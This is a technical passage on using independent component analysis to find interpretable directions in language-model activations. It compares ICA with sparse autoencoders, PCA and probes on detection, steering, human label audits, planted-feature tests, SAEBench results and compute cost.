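The difference of means and the probe detect concepts equally well, but the difference of means steers more than twice as well, as expected from the French example of reading and writing directions. Using labels to choose the latent greatly improves detection but does not improve steering, so picking the best detector from a large set is a poor way to find a writing direction.

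The detection scores warrant some caution because the task is fairly easy. A classifier that only counts words does almost as well as the best methods. In addition, a larger model wrote the positive training examples while Gemma wrote the negative ones, so a direction learned from these labels may partly detect which model wrote the text. That would favour the methods that use labels over a latent chosen by its description.

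Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, dispute the steering result for SAEs. They matched latents to the tags that users gave posts on 11 Stack Exchange forums, and tuned the steering strength for each latent separately. On several forums, their latents steered about as well as LoRA, though still worse than prompting. This is good evidence that poor descriptions held the SAEs back in AxBench. But for each forum they kept at most the 50 best matches between latents and tags, so they chose concepts to suit the latents, which someone who starts with a particular concept can't do.

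### When an unlabelled search still helps

If the concept is known and labels are plentiful, the difference of means is better for finding a writing direction, and logistic regression is better for building a detector. Unlabelled search is most clearly useful when nobody knows what to label.

It may also help when labels are few. Take the earlier feature that scores 20 standard deviations when active, in 2,304 dimensions with Gaussian variation in every other direction. With plenty of negative examples, the whitened difference of means misses the feature's direction by these angles:

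| Positive labelled examples | Error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 67° |
| 10 | 37° |
| 100 | 13° |
| 1,000 | 4° |

A log-cosh search on a million unlabelled activations also gets within about 4° of the feature's direction if 1,000 of them contain the feature. Ten labels plus a search could therefore be as accurate as a thousand labels alone. This calculation makes favourable assumptions, and there is reason to doubt it because SAE latents have failed to help when labels are few.

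Wrong labels are a related case. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent for ungrammatical text that beat logistic regression on apparently mislabelled sentences in a standard grammar dataset. However, the two methods had about the same overall accuracy on corrected labels, so the latent must have done worse on the sentences whose original labels were correct.

ICA is most useful when the labels are confounded with another property. Suppose all the French examples come from a legal archive and none of the English ones do. The labels then can't distinguish French from legal language, and the difference of means is $f + l$. But the two features may be independent in the unlabelled corpus, and ICA can use that to separate them. If 5% of the corpus is French and 20% is legal, a kurtosis search seeded with this difference starts 29° from the whitened French direction and is within 0.2° of it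 after one update. If only 1% is legal, the same procedure finds legal language instead, because the search favours the rarer feature. The researcher still has to read some high-scoring texts to tell which feature the search has found.

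## Checking that a component is a feature

A one-unit search returns a direction whether or not a feature lies along it, so the evidence for a feature has to come from separate tests. Like the scale on which Shi and colleagues grade claims about features, the following tests run roughly from weaker claims to stronger ones:

| Test | Claim it supports | What could pass anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Scores are far from Gaussian on new text | The direction is unusual | Outliers and mixtures of features |
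| A label predicts scores on new text | The score tracks a property that people can describe | A related property that the test sentences didn't rule out |
| The search recovers a planted feature | The method can find features of that kind | A search that misses less cleanly separated features |
| Changing the component has a selective effect | Later layers respond to the direction | An edit that also moves a related feature |

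The planted-feature test is about the method, so passing it doesn't confirm any particular component.

Liu and Han compared kurtosis across directions in GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base. Random directions gave nearly Gaussian scores, and ICA components gave the least Gaussian scores. FastICA searches for non-Gaussian directions, so this mainly confirms that the fits worked.

### The ICA Lens audit

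For a stronger test, Liu and Han drew 50 converged components at random from each model and had expert annotators label them. Some came from the embedding layer, where the vector depends only on the token. The annotators labelled the side of each component with the strongest score. They read high-scoring examples, proposed a label, and wrote sentences that should activate the component along with matched sentences that shouldn't. They revised the label until it fit.

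| Model | High confidence | Medium | Low | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 44 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 43 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B Base | 40 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 127 | 8 | 7 | 8 |

Of the 150 components, 142 got a usable label, although the seven low-confidence labels describe only part of what their components do. With 150 components, the share with high-confidence labels could be anywhere from about 79% to 90% because of sampling error alone.

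One component in layer 10 of GPT-2 Small has the label "Gaming language". Its prompt test gave these scores, in standard deviations:

| Part of the test sentence | Expected | Score | Rank among components |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Don't fight before dragon unless our jungler has Smite up" | High | 21.5 | 1 |
| "the healers get overwhelmed by the damage" | High | 16.4 | 1 |
| "Don't leave before dinner unless everyone has arrived" | Low | 0.2 | 634 |
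| "the team gets overwhelmed by the workload" | Low | $-0.3$ | 471 |

The matched sentences have nearly the same grammar, so grammar can't explain the difference.

A second expert then checked the 127 high-confidence labels. For each one, the expert looked at the evidence and the existing label, wrote new matched sentences, ran them through the model, and graded the support for the label from 0 to 10. The expert judged 121 labels supported and the other 6 partly supported, and gave 112 a score of at least 8.

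Because the sentences were new, this tests prediction as well as description. But the grading was lenient. A GPT-2 component labelled "Scientific research, Citation" got a 9, even though the auditor rewrote the label as "scientific reference-title final period". The original label would lead a reader to expect high scores throughout a scientific abstract, but the new one only at a full stop in a reference list. The auditor also knew the label when writing the sentences, so the two experts did not reach their agreement independently. A stricter test would give only the label to someone who has never seen the component and ask them to pick out the high-scoring sentences from a mixed set.

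The sample also excludes components that were still changing when the fit ended, and the labels cover only one side of each component. The largest gap is the lack of a baseline. Liu and Han compared the kurtosis of ICA components with that of random and SAE directions, but they report no labels for the random or SAE directions under the same protocol, so we can't tell how much of the 85% high-confidence rate is due to ICA and how much to diligent annotators.

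Matched sentences are most informative when they differ in only one respect. Liu and Han tested an SAE latent in Gemma 2 2B whose public label was "positive affirmations and encouragement". It scored 99.5 on a sentence about a woman who loves books, travel, beauty and cheese, 77.0 on the same sentence about a man, and 40.75 on one about a man who loves cars, football and video games. They concluded that the latent is closer to a gendered narrative feature. But the score fell 22.5 points when the gender changed and another 36.25 when the hobbies changed, so a label about hobbies would fit at least as well.

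### Effective receptive field

A component that detects a word needs only that word, while one that detects a topic may need a paragraph. Liu and Han measure this with the effective receptive field (ERF), the number of tokens a component needs in order to respond:

1. Find the component's strongest score and collect the examples with the same sign and at least half that score. There are usually about 20.
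2. For each example, run the model on only the last token, then the last two, and so on up to 11.
3. Record the shortest stretch for which the component has the right sign and ranks among the 15 strongest at the final token. If none works, record 11.
4. Average these lengths over the examples.

The component for "after" has an ERF of 1.0, the "Gaming language" component has an ERF of 3.2, and a Gemma component for references back to one of two recently mentioned alternatives has an ERF of 8.6. Short receptive fields dominate the early layers, and the longest are often most common in the middle layers.

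ERF is an approximate measure, because a component can stay in the top 15 with a much smaller score than it had in full context. Cutting the text also moves the token to the start of the input, where activations are often unusual. Liu and Han call ERF a heuristic and list a better version as future work.

In all three models, components with higher kurtosis tend to have shorter receptive fields, with rank correlations between $-0.41$ and $-0.50$. Liu and Han suggest that this explains an earlier finding that SAE latents with higher kurtosis get better automated interpretability scores. If a component responds to a single word, that word appears in every top example, so the component is easy to label.

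### Kurtosis as a quality score

The full list of audited components makes it possible to check how well kurtosis predicts a good label:

| Excess kurtosis | Components | High-confidence labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 or less | 10 | 1 |
| Above 1.2 and below 50 | 103 | 91 (88%) |
| 50 or more | 37 | 35 (95%) |

Very low kurtosis is therefore a good reason to doubt a component, but above that level kurtosis is a weak indicator of quality. Even in the low group, one component, for a change at a stated time, is well supported despite an excess kurtosis of 1.2. Another component, with an excess kurtosis of 184, got only a low-confidence label, "Memorized string in code snippet". The annotators' software displayed each component's kurtosis, which may have affected their confidence.

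High kurtosis does predict the kind of feature. Of the 37 components with a kurtosis of 50 or above, 34 (92%) respond to a word, a short phrase or a spelling pattern, compared with about 60% of the other components that have a type. Ranking components by kurtosis would put word detectors at the top and topics lower down.

A one-unit kurtosis search has the same bias, because from a random start it favours features with high kurtosis. In layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, the component for "out", "down" and "up" has an excess kurtosis of 61, while the component for having a right or permission to do something has 3.0. If both are features, and features don't outnumber dimensions, a random start would have to align 4.5 times as strongly with the second as with the first for the search to reach the second. Someone looking for a broad concept should start the search near it and use kurtosis only to reject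 directions that are close to Gaussian on new text.

### Earlier tests on word embeddings

Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2023) had already tested ICA components of word embeddings, with better baselines, in *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA*. They used a word-intrusion test, which adds an unrelated word to the top five words on an axis. The intruder is easy to spot when the top words share a theme, as with "hamster" among "windows", "microsoft", "linux", "unix" and "os", and hard to spot when they don't.

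*Revisiting Cosine Similarity via Normalized ICA-transformed Embeddings* (2024) describes an automatic score for the word intrusion test, which divides the average distance from the top words to the intruder by the average distance among the top words. A ratio near 1 means the intruder fits in as well as the other words do.

| Method | Ratio |
|---|---|
| ZCA, a whitening that stays close to the original axes | 1.04 |
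| PCA | 1.13 |
| Varimax, a classical rotation method | 1.26 |
| ICA | 1.57 |

ZCA, PCA and ICA give the same whitened data apart from a rotation, so the differences between them come from the choice of axes. The ICA Lens audit lacks this kind of comparison. The test would also penalise many mixtures, because a mixed axis tends to have top words from two themes.

In *Exploring Interpretability of Independent Components of Word Embeddings*, Musil and Mareček (2024) gave the intruder test to three human annotators. The annotators found the intruder and agreed with one another more often for ICA components than for the original dimensions of word2vec embeddings. Most components were interpretable on only one side. This supports labelling one side at a time, as Liu and Han did, but their audit therefore doesn't show whether the other side has a meaning.

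Yamagiwa and colleagues also tested whether the same components appear in separately trained embeddings. They ran ICA on the embeddings of each of seven languages, with 50,000 words per language, and used translations to match the components. Components for first names, ships and the sea, and plants appeared in every language. They found similar matches between word embeddings and BERT, an early language model from Google. A component caused by a few odd data points in one sample would be unlikely to recur this way.

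But the match is far from complete. Yamagiwa and colleagues used the matched axes to translate English words into five languages, and the top answer was right 19% of the time, compared with 1% for PCA and 85% for a linear map trained on translation pairs. Word embeddings are also an easier case than activations inside a language model, because each word has one fixed vector.

### Directions can look simpler than they are

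Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) found in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* that a single neuron in BERT can seem to encode one simple concept when it actually encodes something far more complex. The same happens with linear combinations of activations, and every ICA component's score is such a combination. A clear theme among a component's top examples is therefore weak evidence that the component matches one feature.

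Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to the geometry of BERT's embedding space and partly to the narrowness of common corpora, which contain only a small fraction of possible English sentences. If sentences with similar meanings have nearby activations, the sentences that score highest along almost any direction will include some that resemble one another.

ICA Lens is less exposed to this illusion than a study that relies only on top examples, because its annotators also tested components on sentences they wrote themselves, which weren't in the corpus. The gaming component scored 16 and 21 on such sentences. A nearly Gaussian direction would be very unlikely to score that high, since the largest of a million independent Gaussian scores is usually about 5 standard deviations above the mean.

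Mixtures of features are a more serious worry for ICA than random directions. An equal mixture of the "after" component and another component from the same layer would still score about 16 on "after" and have a high kurtosis, and an annotator might give it a two-part label. Labels in the audit such as "Water, Removed" and "Happy, Able" could each describe one feature or two. A good baseline would therefore have annotators label a shuffled set of ICA components, deliberate mixtures of them, SAE latents and random directions without knowing which is which. Repeating the search for top examples in several corpora would guard against the other part of the illusion.

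### Untrained networks

A component can also match a real property of the text without reflecting anything the network learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on the Pythia family of language models and on copies with randomised weights. A language model wrote an explanation for each of 100 latents per SAE, then used it to judge whether highlighted tokens activated the latent. The explanations worked about as well for the randomised models as for the trained ones, but much worse in a control that replaced a token's embedding with new random noise every time the token appeared.

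One reason may be that text already consists of sparse features, such as which word is present, and that a random network preserves much of this structure. In a purely linear network, if the input is $x = As$ and the network multiplies it by a random matrix $W$, the output is $(WA)s$, so the feature values $s$ stay the same and only the feature directions change. If $W$ is invertible, ICA gives the same components before and after the random layer, with the same kurtosis and the same labels.

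Heap and colleagues found that latents in randomised models tended to respond to one token or a few at every depth, while latents in trained models responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers. A simple control for one-unit ICA is therefore to repeat the search on a randomised copy of the model and compare the components' receptive fields. The "after" component would probably appear in the copy as well, so finding it is weak evidence that training produced it. A component that needs nine tokens of context and has no counterpart in the copy is better evidence of something learned.

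Similar caution applies to other scores. According to Shi and colleagues, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) found that SAEs whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained SAEs on several standard evaluations.

### Planting a feature

None of these tests can show that a direction is correct, because nobody knows the true directions in a trained network. A researcher can instead add an artificial feature whose direction is known to real activations and check whether the search recovers it. Another option is to generate all the data artificially, as Heap and colleagues did in their toy models. Every feature is then known, but the data lack the outliers and dependence of real activations.

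You can plant a feature by replacing each activation $x$ with $x + s\,a$, where $a$ is a fixed vector and $s$ is 1 at a randomly chosen share of positions and 0 elsewhere. This has to happen before normalisation and whitening, since both can distort the feature. A random $a$ would make the test too easy, because much of it would lie in directions where real activations hardly vary, and whitening would amplify that part. The difference between two randomly chosen activations is more realistic, because it lies mostly in the same directions as real features.

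The measure of success compares the search with the best that any linear readout could do. On documents not used in the search, let $\rho^2$ be the squared correlation between the component's score and $s$, and let $\rho^2_{\text{best}}$ be the same figure for the best linear readout, which the researcher can fit because $s$ is known. The search succeeds if

$$\frac{\rho^2}{\rho^2_{\text{best}}} \ge 0.9$$

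With exact averages, and ignoring the effect of normalisation, this ratio is $\cos^2\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the component and the planted feature's whitened direction. The threshold therefore allows an error of about 18°. A random direction in Gemma 2 2B has an average ratio of about 0.0004, so a component is very unlikely to pass by chance. Superposition limits how accurately any linear readout can recover the feature, and dividing by $\rho^2_{\text{best}}$ keeps a search from failing because of that limit.

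Each planted feature needs three kinds of start:

- **From the exact whitened direction.** If the search leaves it, the objective has no usable peak there, and more searching won't help.
- **From the difference of means of ten labelled examples.** This is how a researcher with a concept in mind would begin.
- **From random vectors.** The success rate shows how often an unguided search would find this feature among all the others. With hundreds of competing features it will usually be low, even when the method works well.

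The test should also vary how often the feature is active. For a signal that scores 20 standard deviations when active, by the earlier error formula, kurtosis should pass and log-cosh should narrowly fail if the signal is active in 100 of a million Gemma activations. Both should pass if it is active in 1,000. The formula assumes Gaussian variation in all other directions. Real outliers could make log-cosh do better than kurtosis, so a large gap between the predictions and the results would suggest that this assumption fails.

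Because the original activations are available, the researcher can also score each one with and without the planted feature. If normalisation is turned off or has little effect, the difference between the two scores is the signal, and the score without the feature is the interference. Shi and colleagues split a linear readout into the same two parts, plus a residual for anything the model of features leaves out.

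Harder versions of this test can reproduce the failures described in earlier sections. The planted direction could lie 53° from an existing component's direction, like the French and legal-language directions, or the feature could be active only on half of the tokens that activate another component, like contracts among legal texts. If a method passes the simple version but fails these, we know which kinds of features it can't isolate reliably. Even a perfect result doesn't show whether the network uses the components the method finds, because the later layers weren't trained with the planted feature.

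### Changing the component

The strongest test is to change the component's score while the model runs and measure the effect. For "Gaming language", lowering the score in a text about games should make game vocabulary less likely in the continuation without affecting the grammar. Changes to other components and to random directions serve as the baseline, with strengths set so that all the changes disturb unrelated predictions equally. Liu and Han ran a related test, targeted probe perturbation, which measures effects on trained classifiers instead of the model's own output.

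The edit has to use the writing direction, because editing along the reading direction can mislead. Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first tracks French, but later layers don't use it. The second is constant on ordinary text, but later layers use it to choose the output language. The vector $(1, 1)$ detects French perfectly, because the second coordinate adds only a constant. Adding this vector to an activation also changes the output language, because it changes the second coordinate. The vector therefore passes both tests even though the network never uses the coordinate that detects French.

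Haufe's formula avoids this error because a coordinate that never varies has no covariance with the score and gets a weight of zero. Here the formula gives $(1, 0)$, and adding this vector has no effect on the output, which is the correct result. The formula can still mix related features that vary together, though. In the earlier contract example, the writing direction also raises "legal text", so checking whether its effect is selective would require testing it on legal texts that aren't contracts.

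## How ICA compares with sparse autoencoders and PCA

Even when a component passes all of these tests, ICA can be the wrong choice if another method finds better directions or more of them. In the two main comparisons on language models, sparse autoencoders (SAEs) clearly outperformed ICA in 2023, while in 2026 ICA did about as well as SAEs at classifying texts and better in small edits. Both studies fitted many components at once, so they are only indirect evidence about one-unit searches.

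### Automated scores in 2023

Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, trained SAEs on Pythia-70M, a language model with six layers and 512-dimensional activations. They compared the SAE latents with ICA components, principal components, single coordinates of the activation and random directions. They scored 150 directions per method with an automated procedure from OpenAI:

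1. Measure the direction's activation on every token of 50,000 text fragments, each 64 tokens long.
2. Show GPT-4 five of the 20 fragments with the highest activations and ask it what the direction responds to.
3. Give the description to GPT-3.5 and ask it to predict the activations on five other high-scoring fragments and five random ones.
4. Correlate the predictions with the real activations. The correlation is the direction's score.

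The SAE latents scored far higher overall, but their lead shrank with depth. They were about level with ICA in layer 4 and barely ahead in the final layer. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that later features may be more complex, and that their effect on the output, which GPT-4 is not shown, may explain them better than the input does. The descriptions were imprecise even for the SAE latents, and the first five in one layer scored between $-0.11$ and 0.57.

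SAEs with half as many latents as dimensions scored about as well as large ones, so ICA's limit of $d$ components doesn't explain its lower scores. A more commonly suggested explanation is that ICA had less data. It converged slowly, so Cunningham and colleagues fitted it to only about 4 million activations from the residual stream and 1 million from the model's neuron layers. They trained the SAEs on 5 to 50 million. When discussing the paper, they said ICA had 10 to 50 times less data, which fits the figures for the neuron layers better than those for the residual stream.

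However, the shortfall probably did little harm. The spurious kurtosis from a single activation, $d^2/N$, is only 0.07 for the older ICA fits, which used 4 million activations in 512 dimensions. It is 5.3 for the 2026 Gemma fits, which had far less data relative to $d^2$.

The software is more likely to have lowered ICA's scores. Liu and Han point out that the 2023 baseline used the standard FastICA program from scikit-learn, a general statistics library. Such programs often fail to converge on raw activations. If that happened in the 2023 fits, their scores would understate what ICA can do.

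The scoring procedure may also favour SAEs. An SAE's encoder cuts off weak readings, so each latent is exactly zero on most tokens, and GPT-3.5 can match this by predicting zero. An ICA score includes interference on every token. In the earlier example with 4,000 features, a quarter of a readout's variance came from its feature, so even predictions from a perfect description would have a correlation of only 0.5 with the score on ordinary text. But Cunningham and colleagues checked whether the cut-off explained the SAEs' higher scores, and concluded that it didn't.

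This study found the link between kurtosis and automated scores mentioned earlier, but the correlation was weak (0.24 in the paper's text and 0.15 in its table).

### Two tests on one news topic

Liu and Han used a different kind of test, taken from SAEBench, a suite of benchmarks for SAEs that Karvonen and colleagues published in 2025. Two of its tests also work for ICA components, and both can use AG News, a collection of news articles sorted by topic.

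Sparse probing measures how well a few features can identify a topic, such as world news:

1. Label the world-news articles as positive and all others as negative.
2. Run the language model on each article and record the activations at one layer.
3. Compute every feature's value at each token, then average it over the article.
4. Keep the $k$ features whose averages differ most between positive and negative training articles.
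5. Train a linear classifier on those $k$ numbers and test it on new articles.

Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) measures whether removing features removes the topic and nothing else:

1. Train one linear probe per topic, each separating that topic from the rest.
2. Choose the $N$ features most associated with world news.
3. Set them to zero and rebuild the activations.
4. Apply all the probes to the edited activations.

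Ideally, the world-news probe fails and the sports probe works as before. A high TPP score requires a large change in the target's probe (the intended effect) and small changes in the others (the unintended effects).

ICA scores can be positive or negative, so Liu and Han split each score $s$ into a positive side, $\max(s, 0)$, and a negative side, $\max(-s, 0)$. The benchmark treats the two sides as separate features.

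### Sparse probing results

Liu and Han ran sparse probing on eight datasets, using layers 6 and 10 of GPT-2 Small and layers 12 and 20 of both Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base. They plot the accuracies against $k$ but don't tabulate them, so this comparison gives rankings rather than exact margins. The broad ranking was the same in all three models, with ICA close to the public SAEs and consistently better than PCA and ITDA.

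*Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)* (Leask, 2025) describes a way to build a large dictionary with less compute. ITDA goes through activations and tries to rebuild each one from existing dictionary entries using matching pursuit, which repeatedly picks the best-matching entry and subtracts it. If the remaining error is too large, the activation itself becomes a new entry. ITDA's entries make weaker detectors than ICA components, possibly because an activation usually contains many features at once.

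On layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, Liu and Han also tested Matryoshka SAEs, using only the inner part of each nested dictionary to bring its size closer to ICA's. These small dictionaries did worse than ICA, so having fewer directions to choose from does not fully explain ICA's good results. But hedging is worst in small inner dictionaries, so this comparison favors ICA.

Averaging over an article probably also helps ICA, because it suppresses the interference that makes a linear readout noisy. Suppose an article has 100 tokens, and a component's scores on unrelated tokens are independent and Gaussian with variance one. If negative scores are set to zero, the average over the article has a standard deviation of about 0.06. A single token with a score of 20 raises the average by 0.2, or 3.4 standard deviations. Ten tokens with a score of 2 raise it by 0.16, although a score of 2 is unremarkable on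 any one token. An SAE gains less from averaging because its encoder has already removed much of the noise. ICA would therefore probably be worse at detecting features at individual tokens than these results suggest.

### What the comparison with PCA isolates

PCA is the most informative baseline for judging ICA's principle of choosing axes by non-Gaussianity. A full ICA fit starts from the same principal directions as PCA, then rescales and rotates them. A linear probe on all the components therefore has the same information with either method, and any difference at small $k$ comes mainly from the choice of axes. ICA's consistent lead is good evidence that non-Gaussianity is a better criterion than variance for choosing axes, and it agrees with the automatic word-intrusion scores described earlier.

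SAEs also beat PCA in an intervention test. Cunningham and colleagues used sentences in which one person gives something to another and the model must predict the recipient's name. They ran Pythia-410M on a version of each sentence with a different recipient, then copied feature values from that run into the run on the original sentence, a few features at a time. In layer 11, they needed to copy fewer SAE latents than principal components to bring the model's predictions equally close to those for the other version. An SAE trained without the sparsity penalty didn't have this advantage. The experiment didn't include ICA.

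PCA and ICA have an advantage over SAEs: with all $d$ components, they can exactly reconstruct the data they were fitted to, whereas an SAE loses part of every activation. When Cunningham and colleagues replaced the activations in layer 2 of Pythia-70M with an SAE's reconstructions, the model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts text, rose from 25 to 40. Newer SAEs may lose less. However, exact reconstruction is not evidence that the components are features, since any invertible matrix achieves it.

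### Why ICA's lead in perturbation fades

In TPP, Liu and Han compared ICA only with public SAEs. ICA led most clearly when they removed a small or medium number of features. In all three models, its intended effect rose quickly after a few removals, while the unintended effects stayed fairly small. When they removed many features, the SAEs caught up with ICA and in some cases overtook it.

Part of the reason is how much of the dictionary each removal uses up. ICA Lens' *Independent Component Analysis for LLM activations*, the project's website, gives this explanation for the rise in unintended effects at $N = 500$. The shares differ a great deal between the two methods:

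| Dictionary | Removable features | Share removed at $N = 500$ |
|---|---|---|
| ICA, GPT-2 Small | 1,536 sides | 33% |
| ICA, Gemma 2 2B | 4,608 sides | 11% |
| SAE with 16,384 latents | 16,384 latents | 3% |

These figures assume that the ICA fit kept all its components. In layers where it kept fewer, the share is higher.

The contrast is even larger on an article about another topic. Every ICA component has a nonzero score on almost every token, so zeroing a random third of the sides removes about a third of the activation's variance in whitened coordinates, whatever the article is about. If 100 of an SAE's 16,384 latents are active on a token, zeroing 500 random latents switches off only about three of the active ones. The chosen features aren't random, but most have little to do with a sports article, so the same reasoning roughly applies to the sports probe.

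The linear algebra also shows that ICA's lead can't last. With a complete set of components, a centred activation is $x = s_1d_1 + \dots + s_md_m$, where $d_i$ is the writing direction of component $i$. A probe with weights $w$ gives the score

$$w^\top x = s_1\,(w^\top d_1) + \dots + s_m\,(w^\top d_m)$$

Setting $s_i$ to zero removes one term. If a few terms contribute most of the world-news probe's score and little of the others', removing them has a large effect on that probe and little effect on the others. Removing all the terms turns every activation into the average one, so each probe's output is the same for every article and no selectivity remains. The TPP curve for a complete basis must therefore rise and then fall. An SAE's curve can do the same, but many more latents have to be removed before it falls.

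SAEs probably start more slowly because a large dictionary splits a topic across many latents. World news, for example, might have separate latents for countries, leaders, treaties and armies. Removing five latents still leaves the probe plenty of evidence, and it loses most of that evidence only when more are removed.

The TPP comparison omits Matryoshka SAEs, which would have been the hardest to beat. According to the *SAEBench* page on Neuronpedia, a website for browsing SAE latents, they did best on TPP among the seven types of SAE that the benchmark's developers trained, at about 20 to 200 active latents per token. Liu and Han tested Matryoshka SAEs only in sparse probing, so their TPP results show ICA ahead only of ordinary public SAEs.

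Results with small budgets are also the closest that either benchmark comes to testing one-unit ICA, because they depend on only a few components. But the benchmark uses labels to pick those components from a full set of hundreds or thousands, which a one-unit search from a random start cannot do.

### Whether ICA and SAEs find the same directions

For each ICA component, Liu and Han looked for the SAE latent in the same layer whose writing direction was most similar. They measured similarity by absolute cosine, which is 1 for directions along the same line and 0 for perpendicular ones. Most components had a moderate match, a few had a close one, and a few had almost none. The typical similarity changed little with layer depth.

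From the 150 components in their human audit, they picked out the lowest, middle and highest match in each model. They then checked whether the nearest latent was active on the text where the component had its strongest score, and how it ranked among the active latents:

| Component | Cosine with nearest SAE latent | Rank of that latent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, "Water, Removed" | 0.10 | inactive |
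| GPT-2, "After" | 0.44 | 1 |
| GPT-2, "Conditional repetition" | 0.75 | 14 |
| Gemma, "71 in No." | 0.09 | inactive |
| Gemma, "Accusation of bad behavior" | 0.43 | 33 |
| Gemma, "Female-centered narrative" | 0.73 | 3 |
| Qwen, "Certain name" | 0.08 | inactive |
| Qwen, "Study protocol" | 0.42 | 1 |
| Qwen, "Either or, Whether or" | 0.68 | 3 |

Chance accounts for the lowest values, because a large dictionary always contains a latent slightly similar to any given direction. If all directions were random, the nearest of 30,000 in GPT-2's 768 dimensions would typically have a cosine of about 0.15, and the nearest of 16,384 in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions about 0.09. The components at the bottom of the range therefore have no real counterpart among single latents. The middle values are far above chance, although the true chance level is probably somewhat higher than these estimates because real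 directions aren't spread evenly.

Even a middle value, such as a cosine of 0.44, means that the component and its nearest latent are 64° apart. The best match in the sample, with a cosine of 0.75, is still 41° apart, so neither method simply reproduces the other.

Still, a large angle doesn't mean the two methods detect different things. The "After" component and its nearest latent are 64° apart (a cosine of 0.44), but that latent is the most active one on the component's top example, which ends in "after". The angle may be large because SAEs split features more finely than ICA does. An equal mixture of $k$ perpendicular directions has a cosine of $1/\sqrt{k}$ with each of them, so a mixture of five latents would give a cosine of about 0.44. Cunningham and colleagues found a latent that responds only to apostrophes, and others that respond to apostrophes in particular contexts, such as contractions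 of "will" and "not". A single ICA component for all apostrophes would be a mixture of such latents.

We can't tell from the cosine whether ICA has merged separate features or the SAE has split one. But it is evidence against a suspicion from the audit that "Water, Removed" blends two features. If the SAE had a latent for each, with perpendicular writing directions, an equal blend would have a cosine of about 0.7 with both, but the actual cosine is 0.10.

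Liu and Han looked for an SAE latent to match each ICA component, but not the reverse. Most latents can't have a separate matching component, because there are only 2,304 components for Gemma's 16,384 latents. Anyone looking for a rare feature in a layer is much more likely to find it in the SAE's larger dictionary.

Where ICA and sparse autoencoders overlap, each can correct the other's labels. The sparse autoencoder latent nearest to the ICA component "Conditional repetition" has a public label about numbers and symbols in mathematics or code. Liu and Han found that this latent also responds to repeated, template-like text that isn't code, which fits the ICA label. Correlating the two methods' scores over many texts would test their agreement better than the angle between directions or a single top example.

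### Responses across a sentence

The two methods also differ in how their scores change from word to word. Liu and Han ran GPT-2 Small on a sentence about Maya, who stops at a bank to deposit a check and withdraw cash. They picked the strongest ICA component and the strongest SAE latent at each token, then plotted each one over the whole sentence. Most SAE latents peaked at one token or a short stretch. Several ICA components varied more smoothly and stayed high over related words, including "bank", "deposit", "check", "withdraw" and "cash".

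A financial component in layer 6 behaved this way, and stayed near zero in a sentence about studying at a library. Another component in the same layer responded most strongly around the words "to study", where the purpose of the visit becomes clear. It also responded when Maya stopped at the bank and waited in line. Liu and Han conclude that such components track a context rather than a single word.

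Part of the contrast may come from how the two methods compute scores. SAE training pushes weak activations to exactly zero, while an ICA score has no cut-off. A plot of absolute ICA scores therefore shows weak responses and interference that the SAE plot leaves out. Applying a threshold to the ICA scores would show how much of the difference remains. The published comparison also uses only one sentence per model.

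A component with a broad response can also be active where its label doesn't apply. In a longer text about Maya, "bank" appears four times, twice meaning a financial institution and twice the edge of a river. In layer 6, a component labelled "Financial" is among the five strongest at all four. This makes sense for the last one, because the text just before it mentions counters, accounts and vaults. But the component is also among the strongest where Maya is sitting on a grassy bank, so it seems to respond partly to the word itself.

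For a one-unit search, this suggests looking at a component's scores over whole sentences before naming it. A component that responds to financial contexts could be mislabeled as responding to the word "bank" if the label is based only on the highest-scoring token.

### What the fits cost

A major argument for ICA is that it needs less data and compute than sparse autoencoders (SAEs). The usual comparison is Gemma Scope, which used billions of training tokens per SAE. *ICA Lens for google/gemma-2-2b* fit ICA using one million tokens and 50 iterations per layer.

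A rough count of multiplications shows where the difference comes from. Each FastICA iteration multiplies the data by the component matrix twice, for about $2Nd^2$ multiplications. Training an SAE with $m$ latents takes about $6dm$ per activation, because the encoder and decoder each take $dm$ and computing the gradients takes twice as much again. These figures are for one layer, and leave out running the language model:

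| Fit | Directions | Activations | Multiplications | Per direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-unit ICA, Gemma 2 2B, 20 searches | up to 20 | 1 million | $7 \times 10^{12}$ | $4 \times 10^{11}$ |
| Full ICA, Gemma 2 2B | 2,304 | 1 million | $5 \times 10^{14}$ | $2 \times 10^{11}$ |
| Small SAE, Pythia-70M | 1,024 | 50 million, three passes | $5 \times 10^{14}$ | $5 \times 10^{11}$ |
| Large SAE, Gemma 2 2B | 16,384 | 4 billion | $9 \times 10^{17}$ | $6 \times 10^{13}$ |

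For Gemma, the large SAE takes about 1,700 times as much computation as the full ICA fit with 50 iterations, which may not be enough for ICA to converge. Liu and Han's best setting for GPT-2 Small averaged about 230 iterations per layer. With that many iterations for Gemma, the ratio falls to about 370.

Training an SAE doesn't have to take much compute, though. Cunningham and colleagues trained SAEs like the small one in the table, and they report that a training run took less than an hour on a single GPU. That is about as much compute as the ICA fit for one Gemma layer. The comparison isn't like-for-like, because Pythia-70M's activations are much smaller, but most of Gemma Scope's compute goes to its large dictionaries and the billions of tokens used to train them.

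The earlier feature that appeared only about ten times in ICA's million tokens would appear about 40,000 times in 4 billion. ICA therefore saves much of its computation by using too few tokens to find rare features.

A one-unit search is the way to find a single direction with by far the least compute. But because of whitening, finding 20 directions this way already takes more compute per direction than a full fit, so it is better to fit hundreds of components together.

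ITDA is another method that takes little compute. Leask reports that it trains in 1% of the time an SAE needs, which made it practical for Llama 3.1 models with 70 and 405 billion parameters. These models are far larger than any in the pre-fitted ICA collection.

Public SAEs already exist for many models, and downloading a suitable one takes less effort than fitting ICA or training a new SAE. ICA saves the most effort when nobody has published a suitable SAE, as with a new model, an unusual layer or a specialised set of texts.

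### How far to trust the benchmarks

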